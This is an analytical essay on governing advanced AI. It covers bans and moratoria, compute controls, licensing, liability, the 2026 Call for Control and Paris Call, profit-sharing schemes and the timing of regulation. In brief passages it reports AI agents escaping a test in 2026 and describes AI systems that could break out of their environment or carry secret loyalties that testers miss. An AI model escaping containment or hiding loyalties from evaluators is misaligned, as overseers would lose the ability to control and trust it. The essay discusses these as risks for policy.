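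For advanced AI, the condition about missed gains is the hardest to meet. A healthy person in a rich country may be content to wait for better medicines, but someone with a fatal illness will not be. The requirement of realism has become somewhat easier to meet, because AI agents escaped a test in 2026 and sceptics can no longer describe that as science fiction. But the incident did limited harm, and the agents came nowhere near taking control of a society.

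Gardiner's conditions also address part of Sunstein's objection, because under them regulators would concentrate on a few realistic catastrophes and leave ordinary risks to cost-benefit analysis. The conditions don't help much when regulating and not regulating could each lead to a realistic catastrophe. For example, a government might fear both losing control of an advanced AI system and a hostile state getting one first.

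### Prohibition and moratorium

A prohibition makes an activity illegal indefinitely, while a moratorium stops it for a period or until some condition is met. In the TIME essay *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called on governments to prohibit superintelligence now and not wait for another warning shot. The argument for such a ban is that people can pass a law after an accident with a limited system but may not get the chance after one with a superintelligent system.

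A ban needs a definition that an inspector can apply, and nobody can measure a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2024) therefore proposes also banning the likely steps towards it, including AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems that can break out of the environment where they run. In practice the plan is a long moratorium, since its first aim is to prevent superintelligence for 20 years.

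*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for its 2023 model GPT-4, by Epoch AI's estimate. They would monitor training runs above 10²² operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a facility open to inspection. People could keep using existing AI.

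MIRI's treaty would also stop research that makes AI training much more efficient, since developers could otherwise build increasingly capable models under the same limit. This may be the hardest part to enforce, because algorithms are harder for inspectors to find than chips, and researchers may not know in advance which ideas will turn out to be dangerous. MIRI's researchers thought their design would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but they warned that further progress could weaken it and accepted that the political will for it did not exist.

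Narayanan and Kapoor oppose this kind of policy, which they call nonproliferation. They argue that the knowledge needed to build powerful models has already spread widely, so a state would need drastic powers to enforce limits on them. They also expect such limits to concentrate AI in a few organisations and make society more vulnerable if one of them fails. The concentration argument works well against rules that let approved companies continue, but less well against MIRI's treaty, which would stop everyone.

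A short moratorium is easier to agree to but may achieve little. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory did. Even if the laboratories had paused, chipmakers could have kept producing chips and researchers finding better methods, so the first model after the pause might have been an unusually large jump. A pause is worthwhile only if people use the time to make AI safer or to prepare for it.

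### Control of computing hardware

MIRI's treaty relies on chips because they are the easiest part of AI development to watch. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explained why in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Large data centres are detectable because they use so much electricity. Suppliers can refuse to sell someone a chip, whereas a published algorithm is very hard to take back. Officials can count chips and estimate their performance. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print their finest patterns.

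Governments can control the chips used for advanced AI by requiring large buyers to register, refusing exports to particular countries, as the United States has done with China since 2022, or ordering a data centre to shut down. Engineers have also proposed chips that report their location or stop working without a renewed permit. These controls need cooperation from the few states where the important suppliers are, and inspectors who can tell whether a data centre's chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

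Better algorithms also weaken the controls. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued for four years, computing needs would halve six times, and a developer who stayed under a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations could do what once took 64 times as many, which is more than GPT-4's training used. Officials would have to keep lowering the ceiling and inspecting smaller and smaller sets of machines. Smuggling and spreading one training run over many sites weaken the controls further.

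In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker raised the more basic objection that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, so a limit on computing power may restrict harmless models and miss dangerous small ones. Computing power is therefore a weak test of whether a particular model is dangerous. Limiting it is better suited to slowing frontier AI development as a whole, which is MIRI's purpose in proposing it.

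### Licensing before development or release

Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to require AI companies to get one licence before developing a system and another before releasing it. For each licence, the company would have to guarantee that the system was safe and controllable. Aguirre also asked for a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors, and for countries to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets.

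The two licences would cover different dangers. A licence for release protects customers and the public from misuse, much as drug approval does. It would not have covered the summer incident, which happened during a test. Only a rule that applies to development can deal with a system that is dangerous before anyone sells it.

A licensing authority needs a legal definition of the systems it covers, staff who understand them, access to the models, and the power to refuse licenses. Above all, it needs reliable safety tests. An aircraft regulator can check a wing against known loads, but no test can yet show that a highly capable AI system will behave well in situations its testers did not think of. If officials took Aguirre's word "guarantee" literally, they could not license any advanced system until the science improved, so the scheme would amount to a moratorium. With a weaker standard, they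 might approve a dangerous system and give the public false confidence.

Officials may also be too cautious. A regulator who approves a harmful product faces an inquiry, while people who would have benefited from a product that never appeared rarely know whom to blame. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, argued on political grounds that strict licensing would concentrate power in the companies that obtained licences and the governments that issued them. Universities and small firms often can't afford the lawyers and long safety reports that large companies can.

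The largest companies do accept some outside checks. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compared plans by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three supported independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagreed about Washington's role. Howard would probably find this agreement suspicious. It could also come from sincere fear of what competitors might build, and we can't tell from the plans alone which motive matters more.

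### Liability

Liability lets companies choose their own precautions and makes them pay damages when those precautions fall short. It prevents harm only through companies' fear of having to pay. Leaving the choice of precautions to companies has a practical advantage, because a company usually knows more about its own models than any official does.

Legal liability is a weak deterrent against catastrophes because the damages would be more than anyone could pay, and after human extinction there would be no court to award them. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the accident. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

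In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk. Companies would then pay for dangerous behaviour before it caused a catastrophe that they or the courts might not survive. Weil would also require companies to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check the companies' precautions. The scheme works only if smaller accidents of the same kind happen before catastrophes, and if judges can estimate how close a case came to something worse.

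Aguirre would go further and make executives criminally liable when their systems cause significant harm. Prison is a stronger threat than a fine to someone whose company could go bankrupt anyway. The threat of prison could also make executives hide mistakes, unless the law protected those who reported them promptly.

Opponents worry most about holding developers responsible for what other people do. In 2024, California considered SB 1047, a bill on safety duties and liability for the largest models. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that developers could not predict every use of their models and that the bill would harm open research. The governor vetoed the bill. In early 2025, the European Commission announced it would withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's revised rules on defective products do cover software, and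 member states have until 9 December 2026 to put them into national law. These rules help people who are injured or lose property, so they are useful mainly for limited harms.

### The Call for Control and the Paris Call

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an international appeal about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has 22 signatories, including the president of the European Commission. The other 21 represent 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Some reports gave higher counts. Aguirre's institute counted 22 countries, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 and the Commission.

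Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates were among them. Stanciuc noted the next day that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not joined. More governments could still do so, and by 2 November about 30 countries backed what appears to be the same appeal, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

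The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region obtain expertise. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. Stubb said that countries could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026).

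None of this is binding. The leaders called for "mandatory" tests, but only a law can make a test mandatory, and the document creates none. They did not propose a prohibition. Their most ambitious request was only that states explore the idea of a new institution.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting President Emmanuel Macron hosted. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists four civil society organisations and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which had been hacked that summer. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury secretary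 took part in the discussions.

The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse for cyberattacks or weapons and loss of control. In doing so, they implicitly admitted that the shared tests a licensing authority would need are not ready. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Finally, they promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This last promise has force only in a country whose authorities have set demanding standards.

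The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) calls the text a "diplomatic statement", and a company that broke its commitments would face criticism but no penalty under it. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version omits it. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but the French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked enforcement power. Stanciuc pointed out that it set no shared limits on risk, so each company can test its models thoroughly and still decide for itself how much danger is acceptable.

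### Would development move abroad?

Critics of strict national rules often argue that developers would move to a country without them. The world would then face the same danger, and the strict country would have less influence over it. This objection has some support, since neither the United States nor China signed either declaration, and most of the leading laboratories are in those two countries.

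Aguirre's proposal to exclude unsafe companies from national markets is one reply. A company that moves its headquarters still wants customers in Germany or Canada. This gives importing countries influence over products, but much less over a model that a company uses only for its own research or that an army builds for itself. Countries can also apply pressure through suppliers. The Netherlands signed both declarations, and ASML's machines give it more influence over advanced chips than its size would suggest. It would still have to persuade its allies, and chips already in use would keep running.

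An agreement between the United States and China would best answer the objection. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that the United States saw no need for global controls, while China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN. China may still refuse to admit inspectors to its data centres. Its position is some evidence against the claim that it would refuse any limit whatever the United States did, although no one has tested this with a serious offer.

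Whether such an agreement could last depends on whether the two governments believe they could control superintelligence. If each thinks that the first to build it will control it and dominate the other, each has a reason to race even if the other stops, and to cheat on any treaty. But if both think that whoever builds it will lose control and everyone will die, neither gains by racing against a rival that has stopped. Each then mainly needs proof that the other has stopped, which chip records and inspections could help provide. Evidence about whether people can control advanced AI would therefore help a treaty more than appeals to goodwill would.

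### The cost of going without

Delaying advanced AI can also lead to deaths if it delays a cure. Suppose advanced AI would save five million lives a year, and a treaty delays it by ten years. Fifty million people would die who could have been saved. With a world population of about eight billion, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The delay would therefore save more lives than are lost if it lowered the risk by one percentage point, but not if it lowered it by only half a point. The figures for AI are invented, but they show that even a high risk doesn't justify a delay unless the delay reduces that risk by enough.

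Counting future people changes the result enormously. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years to someone who wants the greatest total well-being over all time. Few governments would accept such a delay for their present citizens, and Thorstad's calculation is a reason to distrust Bostrom's figure.

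Supporters of strict limits reply that people can have most of the benefits anyway. Aguirre thinks companies could build controllable AI tools to cure diseases and advance science without building superintelligence, and MIRI would let people keep today's systems. This weakens the objection considerably, since many hospitals and firms have hardly begun to use existing AI. But the line between a safe tool and a dangerous system is less clear than these supporters suggest, because the general ability that makes a model useful in science is also what worries people about its successors.

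Enforcing a halt on AI development also carries a risk. As chips and algorithms improve, the enforcing authority would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, perhaps for decades, and a government could use the same powers against its opponents. That could produce the kind of lock-in MacAskill describes, even without an AI system in charge. Treaty drafters can reduce this danger by giving the inspectors' powers an expiry date, limiting them to large data centres and letting courts review the inspectors' decisions, but each of these limits also makes it easier for someone to build the forbidden system in secret.

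## What does constructive governance try to build?

A policy can prevent a catastrophe and still be the worse choice. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance that the weapons cause human extinction within the century. A strong world government could reduce that chance to zero. It would also be more authoritarian and allow less variety of culture and opinion, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If survival without the world government is worth 100 units, refusing it has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has a value of 95. Bostrom's maxipok rule still favours the world government, because it ranks options only by their chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

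William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, who devised the example, accept that maxipok would be right if almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible. The only useful thing to do would then be to move the world from the bad group to the good one. Bostrom suggested that this pattern might hold because a good enough civilisation might keep improving until it came close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi reply by imagining an immortal dictator who learns what is morally right but doesn't care, or who deliberately avoids learning it. That world could turn out anywhere between terrible and excellent. This case shows that middling futures are possible, but it doesn't establish how likely they are.

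### Survival multiplied by value

MacAskill made the general argument in a series of essays called "Better Futures". Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) separates two ways of improving the long-run future. "Surviving", or S, is the probability of getting through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless. "Flourishing", or F, is the expected value of the future if humanity gets through, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. The expected value of the future is then roughly S × F. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) defines "best feasible" as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

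MacAskill's illustrative figures, which are close to his own views, are 80% for S and 10% for F. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Even raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk. Gaining the remaining 0.18 would require solving both problems.

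The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends entirely on the two inputs. The ratio is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S), and Forethought's own range of reasonable estimates makes it vary enormously:

| Chance of surviving | Value if humanity survives | Gain from perfect flourishing ÷ gain from certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

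The ratio is above one whenever S is larger than F. Someone who puts the chance of survival at 20% but agrees with MacAskill about F still gets a ratio of 2.25. The ratio falls to 0.44 for someone who puts survival at 80% and expects a surviving world to achieve 90% of what is possible, and that person should worry more about catastrophe. The main question is therefore whether a world that avoids disaster would fall so far short of what is possible.

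In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that it probably would. Their "common-sense utopia" has a hundred billion happy, free people, no war and a restored natural world, but it might still miss most of the possible value. Its people might own digital beings that deserve rights, or they might stay in one solar system when a civilisation spread across a galaxy could be billions of times better. MacAskill and Moorhouse model the value of the future as several independent factors multiplied together, so one serious failure can ruin the whole, as severe depression can ruin an otherwise fortunate life. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others scores just 0.034.

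However, multiplying the five factors is a strong assumption. If they were averaged instead, the expected value would be 0.5, and with survival at 80% the ratio would drop from 36 to 4. Averaging seems more natural for some goods, since a society with excellent medicine and dull art still has its medicine. The definition of value also has a consequence most people would reject. If the common-sense utopia is worth less than half of the best feasible future, a coin toss between that best future and extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view is not intuitively obvious, and no government could justify such a gamble to its citizens.

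A large problem may be one that nobody can do much about. Forethought guesses that poor futures are a problem about 100 times larger than non-survival and 10 to 100 times more neglected, but also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. For example, a single foundation can stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic, whereas rules on who owns resources in space probably need a treaty. Taken literally, these guesses make flourishing a much higher priority than survival. Forethought claims only that the two are of comparable priority, which is sensible given how rough the numbers are.

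Another of its examples connects the two causes. In it, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best possible, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. People who learn that they have just prevented a catastrophe should be 95% sure that they live in the badly run world. On average, the future they saved is worth 1.9% of the best possible, down from the 10% they would have estimated before learning this. Preventing a catastrophe achieves more if somebody also repairs the institutions that made it likely.

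### Sharing the profits

The most developed constructive proposals concern money. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The amount would depend on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on the portion between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that.

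Suppose a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.4 trillion, about $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion, or $464 billion. In total, it owes $488 billion, slightly under a tenth of its profits.

The promise is cheap if the company makes it while such profits still look unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a 1% chance of them and discounted later payments by about 10% a year, which gave an expected cost in 2019 of around $650 million in 2010 dollars. By comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $414 million in cash that year, also in 2010 dollars. The low expected cost also matters legally, because American courts judge a company's gift by what its managers could reasonably expect when they made it.

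This is probably no longer cheap. OpenAI was worth $850 billion by June 2026, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026), and investors would not value a company that highly if they saw only a 1% chance of enormous profits. At today's world product, the first threshold is a little over $100 billion, roughly the annual profit of the most profitable companies today.

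Elected governments could instead tax the profits and spend the revenue. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall, and would let companies count heavy taxes against what they owe under the clause. But their clause needs the consent of only a few companies, not a legislature, and it could also send money abroad. A tax on American AI companies would mostly benefit Americans, while automation might reduce wages in countries that have no AI company to tax. The clause would be hard to enforce, however. A company could move its profits to an affiliate that never signed, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that careful drafting cannot stop a company determined to break its word.

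A public wealth fund gives citizens part ownership of AI companies. In June 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, paid in shares to a public fund, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested milder versions. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published by his Senate office, Sanders quotes OpenAI's call for a fund that gives every citizen a stake and Anthropic's for "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in A.I." President Trump was also interested in a public stake, although Stan found that no legal mechanism for one existed.

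Scott Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, objected that all these plans leave the shares with the government and none explains how a person would receive a dollar. This is slightly unfair to OpenAI, whose April 2026 policy paper included direct dividends for citizens, as The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reported. The problem is also solvable, as Alaska has shown by paying its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982.

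A conflict of interest would be harder to remove. If a safety rule reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, a government that owned half the company would lose $42.5 billion by enforcing it. Dividends also give people an income without giving them bargaining power, which Kulveit and colleagues worried citizens would lose if states no longer needed their work.

Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) prefers AI that public institutions build themselves. Its example is Apertus, a Swiss public model that does not match the best commercial systems on benchmarks but is far more transparent and respects European copyright rules. The article distinguishes public AI from "sovereign AI", in which a country pays for domestic computing infrastructure but may get no public control. A public model puts pressure on companies only where customers could switch to it,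 which may be possible for routine office work but is much less likely for tasks that need the most capable systems.

### Keeping power divided

Shared profits would do little to make up for a dictatorship. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill collects proposals for keeping power spread out, but warns that he has not examined them deeply and that some may prove harmful. Several address the risk of coups. Developers could make military AI systems loyal to one leader, or give them a secret loyalty that testers miss. A small group could also keep the best systems for strategy and cyberattacks to itself.

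MacAskill suggests requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and securing the models well enough to limit even senior executives' access. An army could buy its AI from several suppliers, with oversight from more than one branch of government. Requiring AI to follow the law protects least against a leader who can rewrite the law, so the separate suppliers and overseers matter more. But each additional supplier is another place from which a dangerous model could be stolen, so measures against tyranny can conflict with measures against misuse.

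MacAskill wants America's allies to keep or expand their part in making advanced chips, so that they have something to bargain with. He also favours founding any joint AI project on temporary terms. His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join. Negotiations on permanent agreements started five years later, and the permanent agreements took effect four years after that. An AI project might be harder to renegotiate, because by then one member could have an advantage that the others could not challenge.

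### Tools for public reasoning

People who share power still need to make good decisions. MacAskill hopes AI will help with fact-checking, forecasting, diplomacy and advice to politicians, and he wants developers to build tools for these tasks sooner than the market would. He also proposes an independent agency that would rate models on how soundly they reason, how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and whether they improve users' understanding of an issue. The agency would lower a model's rating for answers that are true but misleading.

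The obvious danger is that the same abilities make AI good at persuading people of falsehoods. MacAskill thinks society is more likely to use AI advice too little than too much, because government offices adopt new tools slowly, but he offers this as a guess. The rating agency is probably the easiest of these ideas to try, because it needs no new law. However, companies could train their models to do well on its tests without making them more honest elsewhere.

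Voting rules show why it helps to build such things early. In most democracies a voter names a single candidate, which gives little information about what the voter wants. Under approval voting, people mark every candidate they find acceptable, and many researchers consider this better. Few institutions have switched, because a new rule changes who wins, and those who won under the old rule can block it. The best time to choose a good rule is when people are founding an institution and nobody yet knows whom the rule will favour.

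### Developing protection first

In 2002 Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" for the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. The policy aims to influence the order in which technologies arrive. For instance, far-ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs would be most useful if they were common before software made it easy to design a new pathogen.

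*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that widely available AI systems may lag behind the most capable ones. Defenders who get the best systems first could find and repair software flaws before attackers have tools good enough to exploit them. This works only if the people running the software install the repairs, and a hospital with old equipment may be unable to. A program that finds flaws is equally useful to attackers and defenders, so the outcome depends on who gets it first and how fast they act.

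Bernardi and colleagues focus mainly on societal adaptation, which reduces the harm from AI capabilities already in use. They want it to work alongside controls on developers, which they expect to weaken as training gets cheaper. They report that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than OpenAI used to train its 2020 model GPT-3. They compare societal adaptation to climate adaptation, which prepares for warming instead of cutting emissions and receives about 27% of climate finance.

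In one account, harm from AI follows a chain of events: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Licences and moratoriums act on development and spread. Adaptation acts later, by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm or remedying the damage.

Suppose a terrorist group uses AI to attack a city's electricity grid. To avoid the attack, states can agree to trace and prosecute such groups, and the electricity company can look for intruders already inside its systems. To defend against an attempt to cut the power, the company can use its own AI to find and repair weaknesses, and it can exchange warnings with other companies. If the power does go off, hospitals can switch to backup generators, engineers who have practised restarting the grid can do so quickly, and a compensation scheme can spread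 the cost. If avoidance stops half of the attacks, defence defeats half of the rest, and remedies halve the damage from those that succeed, expected damage falls by seven-eighths, as long as no single flaw disables all the layers together.

This is construction with a preventive purpose. The generators and the trained engineers would also help after a storm.

Adaptation takes time. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked. Measures against smoking came decades after people widely understood the danger. Societies may not have decades to adapt to AI, which is one reason Bernardi and colleagues want companies to release powerful systems in stages. They also suggest that government agencies could counter the gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers by removing harmful AI systems from important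 posts, much as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers. This assumes that the agencies would still have the power to remove them.

### Who decides what is good?

Almost everyone wants hospitals to have electricity, but far fewer people agree on what a wealthy society should do with its wealth. The philosopher Karl Popper concluded that governments should find the worst evils and fix them one at a time, which he called piecemeal engineering, rather than aim at an ideal society. Prevention seems to have the wider appeal, judging by Forethought's own figures. Using the US government's figure of $10 million per life, Forethought estimates that Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all, whereas hardly anyone would pay to ensure that distant galaxies were put to their best use.

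People disagree about some harms too. Forethought lists what people with different moral outlooks regard as catastrophes happening now, including more than 70 million abortions a year for opponents of abortion, restrictions on immigration for cosmopolitans, and capitalism for many socialists. People will disagree about AI in the same way. If some AI systems come to have moral status, owning them could be a terrible wrong. If they get the vote, they could soon outnumber human voters and run society. A government that refuses to take a position still makes a choice, because it leaves in place the present rule that companies own their AI systems. Popper's method works well for the electricity grid, but a government can't use it to decide which of these outcomes is the evil.

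Past ideals give a better reason for caution. A society that took slavery for granted would have included it in its plans for a perfect state, and today's blueprints probably contain errors that will look as bad to later generations. Advanced AI makes this worse because it could lock those errors in. MacAskill agrees with this objection in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He observes that many of the utopias described since Plato's *Republic* now look dystopian, and he expects that any designed today would fare no better.

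MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society could still reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see that a good education will help. He borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, which people want whatever their other goals are. The equivalents for a society might be material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds that many possible futures should stay open and that public debate should allow better arguments to win over time.

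Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes partial agreement combined with trade as a more likely route to a very good future than everyone reaching the same moral view. For example, people who want wilderness and people who want cities can divide the land, as long as no one has already taken all of it.

Viatopia answers the objection about blueprints fairly well, but it is not neutral between moral views. Someone who believes scripture has already settled how people should live has little reason to keep the question open. MacAskill also wants viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. It would therefore make some arrangements permanent, though these would be procedures, not final goals. Germany's constitution similarly forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy.

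The idea also does not settle the hardest choices. MacAskill criticises the piecemeal approach because it gives a government no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. His own list includes both abundance and safety, but he does not say how much of one to give up for the other.

The idea is more useful for comparing how easily later generations could undo each proposal. A future parliament could sell a wealth fund's shares or close a rating agency that had done its job badly. Taking the vote back from billions of AI systems would be much harder, because they could vote against the change.

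## When should governments act: now or after learning more?

How easily people can undo a decision also affects when they should make it. A town can close a street to cars for a month without much study, because it can reopen the street if shopkeepers complain. It should learn as much as it can before filling in its harbour, because that is much harder to undo. Governments may find it hard to reverse either choice about an AI system, whether they let it spread or pass a law to stop it.

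### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge described the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", but that once people can see the need, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025).

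Collingridge saw ways to ease the dilemma. As Eguiluz and colleagues explain, he wanted governance that adapts to new evidence, and how hard a technology is to change depends partly on what people decide. For example, a hospital that buys diagnostic software can insist that its records be stored in a format other programs can read. It still won't know in advance whether the software is any good, but it will be able to switch more easily.

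*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes the pacing problem as the difficulty of keeping laws up to date with innovation when they take several years to enact, and cites Larry Downes's work from 2009. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on the same problem. In the introduction, Andrew Askland gives the example of privacy law, where legislators write rules for the data-collecting practices they can see, and companies soon adopt practices that the wording doesn't cover.

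The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma need different remedies. A parliament that could pass laws overnight would avoid the pacing problem, but it still wouldn't know what rules to write for a system nobody had used. Better forecasts would help with Collingridge's dilemma, but they wouldn't speed up legislation.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists can use option value to quantify the value of waiting. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper Claude Henry published the same year. Many economists call it "quasi-option value", because "option value" already had another meaning in their field.

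The standard example is a forest that officials could clear for farmland. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, works through such a case, simplified here. Clearing the forest now is worth 200. Keeping it for good is worth 320 if its plants turn out to contain valuable genetic information and 60 if they don't. The two outcomes are equally likely, so keeping it is worth 190 on average, and an ordinary cost-benefit comparison favours clearing. But officials could also keep the forest for now and decide once biologists have studied it. They would then keep it if the plants are valuable, which is worth 320, or clear it late if they aren't, which is worth 140. Waiting is therefore worth 230 on average, 30 more than clearing now, which is the best commitment they could make today. That difference of 30 is the quasi-option value.

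Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the mathematics behind the 1974 paper. If A and B are the uncertain future values of two choices, then E[max(A, B)] is at least as large as max(E[A], E[B]). On average, choosing after the facts are in is never worse than choosing now based on the averages. This holds even if the decision-maker isn't averse to risk. Fisher admitted that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had used the averages anyway. He also stressed that waiting has this value only if the decision-maker learns something by it, a condition people often forget. A government that postpones an AI law for three years and funds no research in the meantime may gain very little.

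Whether waiting preserves options depends on who waits. In the forest example, the loggers wait, so the trees stay up. A government that waits while companies publish the weights of powerful models (the numbers that make the models work) is letting the loggers in, because nobody can recall every copy of a published model. In that case, the option value argument usually made for waiting supports early restraint instead.

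Rules can also impose irreversible costs. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, pointed out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, with opposite implications for when to act. If a power company installs scrubbers on its chimneys and acid rain turns out to be harmless, it cannot get the money back, which is a reason to wait. Damage to a lake may be permanent, which is a reason to act early, even when an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject the policy.

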